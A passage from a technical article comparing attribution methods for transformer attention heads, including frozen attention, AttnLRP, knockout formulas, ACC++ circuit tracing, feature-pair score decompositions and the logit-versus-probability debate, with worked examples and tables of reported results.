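| Recomputed softmax | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The temperature adjustment makes the overestimate for the single change much worse. It improves the prediction for the joint change, but that prediction still misses over 40% of the effect.

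Replacing one token's key changes one score per row, so that key should get little credit if another token carries the same information. A new query, or a change to an earlier component that writes to several tokens, may take weight away from the redundant tokens together. The softmax correction in AtP\* already handles a new query, but it treats keys one at a time. A researcher has to patch both keys together to measure their joint effect, much as ATMAN suppresses groups of similar tokens.

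Edin and colleagues also distinguish components that already contribute from those that start to contribute only after something else has failed. They think only the first kind deserves credit. For example, even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo, we wouldn't say that cancer killed him in 1914.

That distinction leaves out backup components, which matter to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies backups among whole heads. Three heads contribute much of GPT-2's preference for the right name when it completes a sentence. Removing all three reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal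 effect in the intact model as a head with no role, so no score based on those three quantities can distinguish them, whatever temperature its softmax uses.

Their method instead measures how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone. It recovered the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking computed on the intact model reached 0.67.

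Redundancy is easier to detect within a single head, because the knockout formula accounts for the weight that a barely attended token would gain if another token were removed. If the weights are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 and the gradients are 1, 1 and 0, attention times gradient gives the second token only 0.015. Without the first token, the second would get 75% of the weight, so the target would fall by about 0.25 instead of almost 1.

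## Should attribution stop at the weights or pass back through the softmax?

The credits discussed so far belong to scores and weights inside a head, but most people want to know how much each input token contributed. To find out, a method has to pass credit backwards from each head through the earlier layers. At every head, it can send credit only to the value vectors, or it can also send some through the softmax to the queries and keys.

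Sending credit to the values alone is called *frozen attention* because it treats the attention weights as constants. It ignores every effect a token has on those weights. The best-known rule for passing credit through the softmax includes those effects, but the credits it gives to individual scores depend on an arbitrary offset. Experiments comparing the two have had mixed results, partly because the methods also differ in other ways.

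### Two paths from a token to the output

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the exact gradient of a small text classifier, and their formula separates the two paths. The classifier has one attention layer and no residual connections, and a special classification token supplies the query. For one head, let $x_j$ be token $j$'s vector and let $W_v$ and $W_k$ be the matrices that turn it into a value and a key. The gradient is then

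$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = A_j W_v^\top u + A_j (g_j - \bar g)\, \frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The first term is the effect of the token's value, and the second is the effect of its key. Multiplying by $x_j$ gives the gradient × input credit:

$$A_j g_j + s_j A_j (g_j - \bar g)$$

The value path contributes the attention weight times its gradient, and the key path contributes the attention score times its gradient. Freezing the attention weights drops the key-path term. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this term is zero anyway if the token's value vector equals the head's current output.

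The formula treats the query as fixed. In a full transformer, the token at the query position also affects the head through its query, and a token can affect other tokens' queries and keys if an earlier layer copies its content to them.

### The conservation argument for freezing

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, argue for frozen attention on the grounds of *conservation*, the requirement that the credits for a layer's inputs add up to the credit for its output. Gradient × input breaks this rule in an attention head. The value vectors in a row receive $\bar g$ in total, which is all the credit that belongs to the head. But the keys receive a further amount $C$, and the query receives $C$ again, where

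$$C = \sum_j s_j A_j (g_j - \bar g) = \sum_j A_j (s_j - \bar s)(g_j - \bar g)$$

and $\bar s$ is the attention-weighted average score. $C$ is the attention-weighted covariance of the scores and the weight gradients. It is positive when the head gives higher scores to tokens that help the target more, so a head that attends to the right tokens gets too much credit in total. (Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, but both extra terms in their general formula are covariances, so it holds without that assumption.)

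To fix this, they freeze the attention weights during the backward pass, which takes a single function call in PyTorch. They also freeze the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by, because conservation fails even more badly there.

They tested each change on nine datasets of texts, molecules and handwritten digits. Starting from a blank input, they restored the tokens with the most credit first and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The averages below are calculated from their published results.

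| Treated as constant | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.728 |
| Attention weights | 0.737 |
| Normalisation | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. Adding frozen attention to it improved the result on all nine datasets, but by only 0.006 on average.

Jain and Wallace had made the same cut in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which tested whether the attention weights of text classifiers agree with other measures of a word's importance. For the gradient measure, they disconnected the attention module from the backward pass, so the gradient described how the prediction depends on the words while attention stays fixed. Their other measure was *leave-one-out*, the change in the prediction when one word is removed and attention is recomputed. The weights agreed poorly with both, but the two measured different things,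 since only leave-one-out includes a word's effect on where the model attends.

### A word that only steers

Suppose a model has to complete the text "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in Japan. Tokyo is in". The second "Tokyo" determines which country the model has to look up. An early layer copies it to the last position, where it only supplies the query of a later head. That head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Japan" and 0.1 on "France". The target is the logit of "Japan" minus the logit of "France", and its gradients with respect to these weights are 2 and −2, so the head contributes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

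If we remove the second "Tokyo" and the query becomes zero, all the scores are equal, so each country gets half the weight and the contribution falls from 1.6 to 0. Frozen attention nevertheless gives 1.8 to "Japan", −0.2 to "France" and nothing to the second "Tokyo". These credits sum to 1.6, so they pass a conservation check. The first "Tokyo" would also get nothing if its only role were to mark "Japan" as the position to attend to.

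This omission matters most to researchers who study how a model finds information, because freezing attention gives every query and key in the model zero credit. Position can also get no credit, since many models encode it only in the queries and keys. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues more broadly that existing relevance-propagation methods for transformers overlook positional encoding altogether.

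### How AttnLRP passes credit through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend layer-wise relevance propagation so that credit also reaches the queries and keys. The head's output is a sum of products of weights and values, and their method splits the credit for each product equally between the two factors. Attention weight $A_j$ therefore receives

$$R_j = \tfrac12 A_j g_j.$$

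(Here $g_j$ is a modified gradient, because AttnLRP also has its own rules for the layers after the head.) The method then passes this credit through the softmax with the rule

$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R_j - A_j \sum_k R_k \Big).$$

The credits of the weights in a row sum to $\frac12 \bar g$, so substituting them gives

$$R(s_j) = \tfrac12\, s_j A_j (g_j - \bar g),$$

which is half the score times the score gradient. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, also prove that the softmax rule is just gradient × input applied to the softmax. A score is itself a product of a query and a key, so a second equal split gives each of them half of $R(s_j)$.

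Multiplying the score gradient by the score brings back the problem of the arbitrary offset. In the row with weight gradients 4, 3 and 1, scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 produce the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows this product before AttnLRP halves it.

| Token | Drop after knockout | Original scores | All scores raised by 2 | All scores lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.31 | −0.49 |
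| 2 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Lowering all the scores by 2 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it reverses the credits of tokens 1 and 2 and gives token 3 the most credit. The total is still the covariance $C$ from the conservation argument, because adding a constant $c$ to the scores adds $c$ times each token's score gradient to its credit, and the score gradients in a row sum to zero.

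The offset affects the credits of individual keys but not the query's credit, which depends only on the row total. If the offset comes from an explicit key bias, the rule for linear layers removes it from the tokens' credits one step further back, by giving the bias its own share. If it comes from a component that all the token vectors have in common, it stays in the tokens' credits.

### Most of the credit stops at the softmax

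AttnLRP doesn't conserve credit at the softmax. In the three-token row, the weights receive 1.55 in total and the scores only 0.20, so 87% of the credit is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. Even if all the scores are zero, each of $N$ tokens still gets a weight of $1/N$, so part of the output doesn't come from the scores, and part of the credit should not pass back to them.

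Earlier rules preserved the total credit when passing it back through the softmax, and the results could be useless. Achtibat and colleagues compared the options on a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. With frozen attention or AttnLRP, the credits lay between −4 and 4. With two of the rules that preserve the total, they reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, and the heat maps looked like random noise. Those rules can assign substantial credit to a score close to zero, and the next step divides that credit by the score.

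The three methods distribute the credit for one row as follows. Amounts in brackets are for the "Tokyo" example, where $\bar g$ is 1.6 and $C$ is 0.79.

| Recipient | Gradient × input | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | $\bar g$ (1.60) | $\bar g$ (1.60) | $\frac12 \bar g$ (0.80) |
| Keys | $C$ (0.79) | 0 | $\frac14 C$ (0.20) |
| Query | $C$ (0.79) | 0 | $\frac14 C$ (0.20) |

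Removing the second "Tokyo" lowers the target by 1.6, but AttnLRP credits it with only about an eighth of that. The gap grows as the softmax saturates. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, removing "Tokyo" would lower the target by 1.96, but its credit would fall to 0.05. Recomputing the softmax for the changed query, as AtP\* does, gives the full 1.96.

The table also shows that AttnLRP, unlike frozen attention, passes credit back through the softmax and halves the credit that the values receive. Credit is halved at each layer where it passes through the values, but not where it follows the residual connection. Tokens whose content reaches the output through the values of more layers therefore lose credit relative to the others, even if no head's attention depends on them.

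*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues against the equal split itself, because the result can depend on how a programmer groups a multiplication. For example, if the output is $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the rule splits the output of 24 into 6, 6 and 12 when the program computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but into 12, 6 and 6 when it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$.

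An experiment confirmed the effect in two small attention networks that classify images of digits and have no softmax. The networks compute the same function with the operations grouped differently, yet AttnLRP's credits for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in an ordinary head prevents this regrouping, so the experiment shows a weakness of the rule but not how much it matters in practice.

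### Evidence in favour of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with frozen attention on several models. For the first three rows of the table below, they removed tokens from least to most relevant, then from most to least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For the last two rows, they checked how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question.

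| Model and data | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7B, IMDB film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia text | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD questions | 0.50 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP performs best in every comparison, but its gains for the vision transformer and Flan-T5 are small. The much larger gain for Mixtral can't be due to attention alone. Mixtral also uses a softmax to route tokens between groups of neurons, and its feed-forward layers multiply activations together. AttnLRP has rules for these operations too, and Achtibat and colleagues link the larger gains to such components.

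Arras and colleagues tested six language models on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They used more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The letters on the table are". They attributed the difference between the logit of the predicted verb form and that of the other form. A good attribution should highlight the subject, so they counted how often the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit.

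| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT-large | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 88.5% |

AttnLRP does better in BERT and much better in Llama, but worse in GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention but doesn't trace credit back through the feed-forward layers, did best in GPT-2. It found the subject in 86.7% of sentences with GPT-2 small and 88.5% with GPT-2 XL, but in 69.0% and 61.4% with the two Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply activations as Mixtral's do, which may account for part of AttnLRP's lead there, but BERT and GPT-2 have no such layers, so this can't explain the difference between those two.

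This test also assumes that the model uses the subject to choose the verb form, which is reasonable because the models chose the right form at least 92% of the time despite the misleading noun. But the test rewards a method for finding the right word and doesn't check whether the size of the credit predicts anything.

### Evidence in favour of freezing

You et al. used leave-one-out as the standard for judging each method. They took BERT-base models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, hid one token at a time, and measured the change in the predicted class's logit. They then calculated the correlation between these changes and each method's credits, averaged over reviews. SST contains single sentences, and IMDB contains long reviews. The table also includes the area between the two removal curves, as in the test by Achtibat et al.

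| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal area, SST | Removal area, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, frozen attention tracks leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. On IMDB, the two are practically tied.

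To find which layers cause the difference, You and colleagues froze attention in some layers and used AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, freezing only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all twelve, while freezing only the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and late layers, but their IMDB results don't support this. On IMDB, freezing the first six layers gave 0.29 and freezing the last six gave 0.26. Freezing only the last two gave 0.20, below AttnLRP's 0.25.

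Their normalisation may also affect the correlations, because they divided each set of credits by its sum, and a negative sum reverses every sign. A negative sum is less likely with frozen attention, whose credits add up to roughly the logit, than with methods that don't conserve credit.

### Why do the studies disagree?

One reason is that You et al. removed tokens by hiding them with the attention mask, so their leave-one-out test is a knockout in every head and layer. AttnLRP's key credit contains the score as a factor, which the knockout formula doesn't, so the credit can have the wrong sign, as it did for token 1 when all the scores were lowered by 2.

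Frozen attention doesn't match the knockout formula either, because it doesn't subtract the mean gradient, but its credits contain no arbitrary score offset. The SST result is therefore evidence against multiplying by the score, and weaker evidence about whether credit should pass through the softmax at all. A method that sent back $A_j(g_j - \bar g)$ without multiplying by the score would test that better, but You and colleagues did not include one.

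They suggest a different cause. They argue that the local gradient misses the large effect of removing a token when a row's scores are large but similar, which makes its attention flat. This is unlikely for a single token in one head, because the score gradient is closest to the knockout effect when attention is flat. Large, similar scores do cause trouble for AttnLRP, because its rule multiplies their large shared offset into every credit.

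The tests also treat redundant words differently. Leave-one-out gives them low scores, but cumulative removal eventually removes the repeats too. In the table above, leave-one-out has a smaller removal area than AttnLRP or frozen attention on both datasets, and on IMDB its area is less than half of theirs. A method can therefore order tokens well for cumulative removal without closely matching the effects of removing single tokens.

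No single factor accounts for all the results. In BERT-base, AttnLRP finds the subject of a sentence more often than frozen attention but matches leave-one-out less well on SST, so the model alone doesn't determine the winner. On IMDB, AttnLRP has the larger removal area in LLaMa 2 and frozen attention has the larger one in BERT, so the dataset doesn't determine it either. (The two IMDB tests also differ in detail, because You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 tokens to save time.)

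None of these comparisons separates the effect of the softmax step from that of halving the value credits. Even the layer-by-layer experiment changes both at once. Comparing GIM with AttnLRP doesn't help, since both pass credit through the softmax. A controlled test would need two more methods, one that halves the value credits but passes no credit through the softmax, and one that keeps the value credits whole and adds the key and query credits. If halving alone lowered the correlation on SST from 0.52 to about 0.22, the softmax rule would not be the cause.

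## When explaining why a head attends to a token, should the score or the weight be explained?

The methods described so far assign credit for the model's output. To explain why a head attended to one token and not another, a researcher instead assigns credit for the attention itself to the earlier parts of the model that shaped the query and the keys. A score is much easier to divide among those parts than a weight, because it splits into an exact sum. But the head uses only the weights, and a component can raise a token's score without raising its weight. The weight is therefore the better target, provided that the method can handle a saturated softmax.

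### A score splits exactly into pairs

A token's internal vector is the sum of its embedding and everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have added to it. Let $x_a$ be what component $a$ added at the query position and $y_{b,j}$ what component $b$ added at token $j$. Let $\Omega$ be the head's query matrix multiplied by its transposed key matrix. Ignoring biases and normalisation, the score is

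$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} x_a^\top\, \Omega\, y_{b,j}.$$

Each term belongs to one pair of components, and there is no approximation.

Kamath and colleagues split the internal vectors into *features* instead of components. Features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each internal vector from a few recurring parts. Researchers label features by the text that activates them. The score is then a sum of terms for each pair of query and key features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

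They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method used frozen attention, so it could only show that the predicted "Sally" came from the "Sally" in the prompt. The pairs explain why the relevant heads attended there. One kind of pair matches names in general, and another matches names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

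Another prompt is a question about whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, pairs of "yellow" query features and "banana" key features raise the score, and in others they lower it. With "red" query features instead, the effects reverse. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

### Contributions that change no weight

A key bias is the simplest case of a useless contribution. The head from the first section has the query $(1, 2, 0, 1)$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the bias $(2, 1, 0, 2)$ is added to every key. Its dot product with the query is 6, or 3 after scaling, so the scores rise to 5, 4 and 3. The weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but an exact division of token 1's score now gives the bias 3 of the 5 points, or 60% of the credit.

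Namazifar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base from scratch without key biases. GPT-2's average test loss was 2.9250 without the biases and 2.9251 with them, and RoBERTa's was 5.8909 without them and 5.8890 with them. Unlike key biases, query biases affect the attention weights, because their dot product with each key differs from token to token. Replacing the query biases of a trained RoBERTa-large with random numbers cut its accuracy on MNLI from 90.6% to 41.0%.

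Key biases do affect the attention weights in some models that use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, write out the score for Pythia, which has both rotary encoding and key biases. The rotation applies to the bias too, so the amount the bias adds to the score depends on the distance between the two tokens and can favour some distances over others.

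The problem extends beyond biases, because attention is "fully determined by differences in scores" (*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, 2024). A component that raises token 1's score by 4 and every other token's score by 5 gets positive credit for token 1's score, even though it reduces token 1's weight.

Feature pairs have the same weakness. If part of the key vector is the same at every token, its pairs add the same constant to every score in the row, which doesn't affect where the head attends (ignoring rotary encoding). But pairs of a query bias and a key feature can be informative. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that such a pair makes some heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query.

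They acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain competition between tokens. Since they can compute the pairs at every token, a researcher can look for contributions that lowered the scores of competing tokens. But they had no automatic way to pick out the important contributions, so someone has to inspect them by hand.

### A linear substitute for the softmax

*Attention-causal communication* (ACC), by Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looks for a small set of earlier contributions without which the head would not have attended to a given token. The formula on their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, compares the token's score with the plain average of the other $n - 1$ scores:

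$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_k$$

They call this quantity *relative attention*. It is linear in the scores, so it can still be divided exactly among components. Anything that raises every score in the row by the same amount cancels out. Relative attention is positive whenever the token has more than an equal share of the weight.

The converse doesn't hold. If one token has a score of 5, a rival has 8 and eight other tokens have 0, the first token's relative attention is 4.1, but its weight is only 0.05, half an equal share. This happens because relative attention uses the plain average of the competitors' scores, which the eight zeros keep low, while the rival dominates the softmax.

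A made-up row of four tokens shows how this affects the credit. The scores are 7, 5, −5 and −5, so the first token has a weight of 0.881, the second has 0.119 and the other two have almost nothing. Four components supply the scores, and one of them, Z, acts like a key bias.

| Component | Adds to the four scores | Credit for $s_1$ | Credit for relative attention | Integrated gradients on $A_1$ | Loss of weight if removed |
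|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4, 4, −2, −2 | 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| X | 0, 0, −6, −6 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Y | 0, −2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing Y would lower token 1's weight to 0.5, a far larger drop than removing any other single component would cause. Yet Y gets no credit when the score is explained, because it affects the weight only by lowering the competing token's score. Relative attention correctly gives Z no credit, but it gives X six times as much credit as Y, even though X lowers two scores that are already too low to matter.

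### Integrated gradients on the weight

The improved method of Franco and colleagues, ACC++, makes the weight itself the target. It uses integrated gradients along a path that multiplies every score in the row by a factor $t$, which rises from 0 to 1. The path therefore starts with equal weights and ends at the real row. Let $c_{ik}$ be what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $k$, and $A_k(t)$ the weights along the path. The credit of candidate $i$ for the weight of token $j$ is

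$$\int_0^1 A_j(t)\Big(c_{ij} - \sum_k A_k(t)\, c_{ik}\Big)\, dt.$$

The sum accounts for competition between tokens. It is the average of the candidate's contributions to the row, weighted by attention, so tokens with more weight count for more. A candidate gets positive credit at a given point on the path only if it adds more to token $j$ than this average. If it adds the same amount to every token, the difference is zero at every point. The formula is the same as the score gradient's, with the contributions $c_{ik}$ in place of the weight gradients.

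The candidates' credits add up to $A_j - 1/n$, the difference between the real weight and an equal share. In the example, that is 0.881 − 0.25 ≈ 0.63. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

Integrating along the path also still assigns credit when the softmax is saturated. If every contribution in the example were ten times as large, token 1 would have all but about two billionths of the weight, and the ordinary gradient of that weight would be almost zero. The integrated credits would still add up to 0.75, because the path begins where the softmax is not saturated. This path consists entirely of real softmax outputs, unlike the one Hao and colleagues used.

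A component's integrated credit can differ from the effect of removing it. In the table, W and X each get 0.15, although removing either alone changes the weight by only 0.004. Both suppress tokens 3 and 4, so if one is removed, the other still suppresses them. Removing both would lower the weight to 0.32.

ACC++ uses the credits only to rank candidates. It removes the candidate with the highest credit, recomputes the softmax but not the credits, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The threshold is $k/n$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5, a range Franco and colleagues chose by looking at the distribution of attention weights. With $k = 2.5$ and four tokens, the threshold is 0.625. ACC++ would stop after removing Y, because that lowers the weight to 0.5.

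### Smaller circuits, for more than one reason

ACC++ traces a whole circuit by working backwards through the model. It starts with components that directly affect the answer's logit and explains the attention of the heads among them. It then explains the attention of any heads found this way, and repeats the process. The nodes of the circuit are components at particular tokens, and the edges are the contributions that caused the attention. Franco and colleagues compared the results with ACC's on *indirect object identification*, the names task described earlier.

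| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

In Gemma-2 2B, the circuit has about an eighth as many nodes and a thirty-third as many edges.

This can't be credited to the new target alone, because Franco and colleagues also changed what counts as a candidate. Both ACC and ACC++ use a singular value decomposition to break the matrix $\Omega$ into separate channels. Each channel multiplies one direction in the query token's vector by one direction in the other token's vector. ACC chose the channels and the components separately. In ACC++, a candidate is one component writing in one channel, so the method can keep a component's contribution in one channel and leave out the rest. Most of the contributions it selects use a single channel.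 Running the new candidates with the old relative attention would separate the effects of the two changes.

The stopping rules differ as well. According to the poster, Franco and Crovella select contributions until they account for all of the relative attention. Without those contributions, the token would have at most an equal share of the weight, $1/n$. ACC++ can stop while the token still has up to 2.5 times that share, which is easier to reach. In the four-token row, ACC would need W, X and Y, while ACC++ needs only Y. Some of the reduction may therefore come from a looser definition of "not attending".

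A smaller circuit is an improvement only if it still contains what matters, and the evidence that ACC++ circuits do is fairly good. They match previously published circuits about as well as ACC circuits do. Removing the selected contributions also changes performance on the names task more than removing random ones, even though it hardly alters the internal vectors.

The circuits can also show that the same head attends to the right name for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 copies the name that answers the prompt. When that name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark it with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head matches that feature. When the name comes first, the match depends on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of the contributions in GPT-2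 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted. ACC++ also can't explain what caused an MLP layer to write a contribution, so its traces stop there.

The same subtraction could help with the feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues. For each pair, a researcher could subtract its attention-weighted average contribution over the row from its contribution to the attended token's score. Pairs that raise every score in the row equally would drop off the list, and pairs that lower the score of a strong competing token would rank higher. In a saturated row, the average would have to leave out the attended token, or the subtraction would cancel nearly all of each pair's contribution.

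### The same dispute about classifier outputs

An image classifier usually ends with a softmax that turns one logit per class into probabilities. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to explain the logit or the probability, and each choice has the same weakness as its counterpart in attention. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider an input that raises every logit equally. Explaining the chosen class's logit gives this input credit even though it doesn't change any probability.

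Explaining the score can mislead badly. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding the same quantity to all its logits, equal to ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. This left the probabilities unchanged for every image. Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, had correctly located a football in the original model. In the altered model, the map for the logit highlighted the top-left corner, while the map for the probability did not change.

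Explaining the probability fails when the classifier is very confident. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $c$, before the method discards negative values, and let $p_c$ be the probability of that class. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that the map for the probability is

$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (E_c - E_k).$$

This has the same form as the pairwise version of the score gradient. Subtracting the other maps is useful. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. However, if $p_c$ is almost 1, all the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is the map. In Cai's example, a network identified an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and only the logit map highlighted the animal.

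Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability, but suggest the logit for methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients can vanish. For path methods such as integrated gradients, they recommend the probability, which matches the choice in ACC++. Their third suggestion, the logarithm of the probability, removes the factor $p_c$ from the formula but leaves the small factors $p_k$, so it doesn't help with the axolotl example.

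Cai's proposal, called ReST, adds the logit and the log-probability together. Its map is

$$E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (E_c - E_k).$$

The first term doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident, and the second reduces the influence of other classes when it isn't. In Cai's examples, the combined map highlights the axolotl and not the dog. But the first term is the plain logit map, so ReST has the offset problem too, and adding the same quantity to every logit, as in the altered VGG19, would change its map. For a very confident classifier, ReST is practically the same as explaining the logit.

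The *log-odds*, $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, avoid both problems. Their gradient compares the chosen class with a weighted average of the other classes, where the weights are those classes' probabilities rescaled to sum to one. An offset shared by all classes cancels, and the comparison doesn't shrink as $p_c$ approaches 1. The log-odds of an attention weight can be used in the same way. In the four-token row, their gradient gives Y a credit of 2.0 and the other three components almost nothing. These credits agree with the effects of removing the components one at a time, but unlike integrated gradients, they don't show the joint role of W and X.

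### Why the advice reverses inside the network

The classifier debate is about which quantity to explain, so it is a close analogy when the target is an attention score or weight, as in this section. But most of the methods in earlier sections explain the model's output $L$ by differentiating it with respect to the score or the weight. The softmax is then on the other side of the derivative, and the strengths and weaknesses of the two options are swapped.

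| Derivative | Affected by a shared offset | Vanishes when the softmax saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Of a logit or attention score | Yes | No |
| Of a probability or attention weight | No | Yes |
| Of $L$, taken at an attention weight | Yes | No |
| Of $L$, taken at an attention score | No | Yes |

In the first row, the offset is added to all the logits or scores. In the third, it is a constant added to all the weight gradients, as when someone moves a value bias. Someone who followed the advice to avoid vanishing gradients by using the "pre-softmax" quantity would take the gradient at the attention scores, which is where it vanishes.

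One of the main arguments for explaining probabilities also does not apply to attention. Lerma and Lucas point out that when there is a single correct class, the loss a classifier learns from depends only on that class's probability. The gradient of that probability therefore captures an input's whole effect on the loss. No such loss applies to a single attention weight, so even a complete explanation of why a head attends to a sink may describe attention that contributes almost nothing to the prediction.
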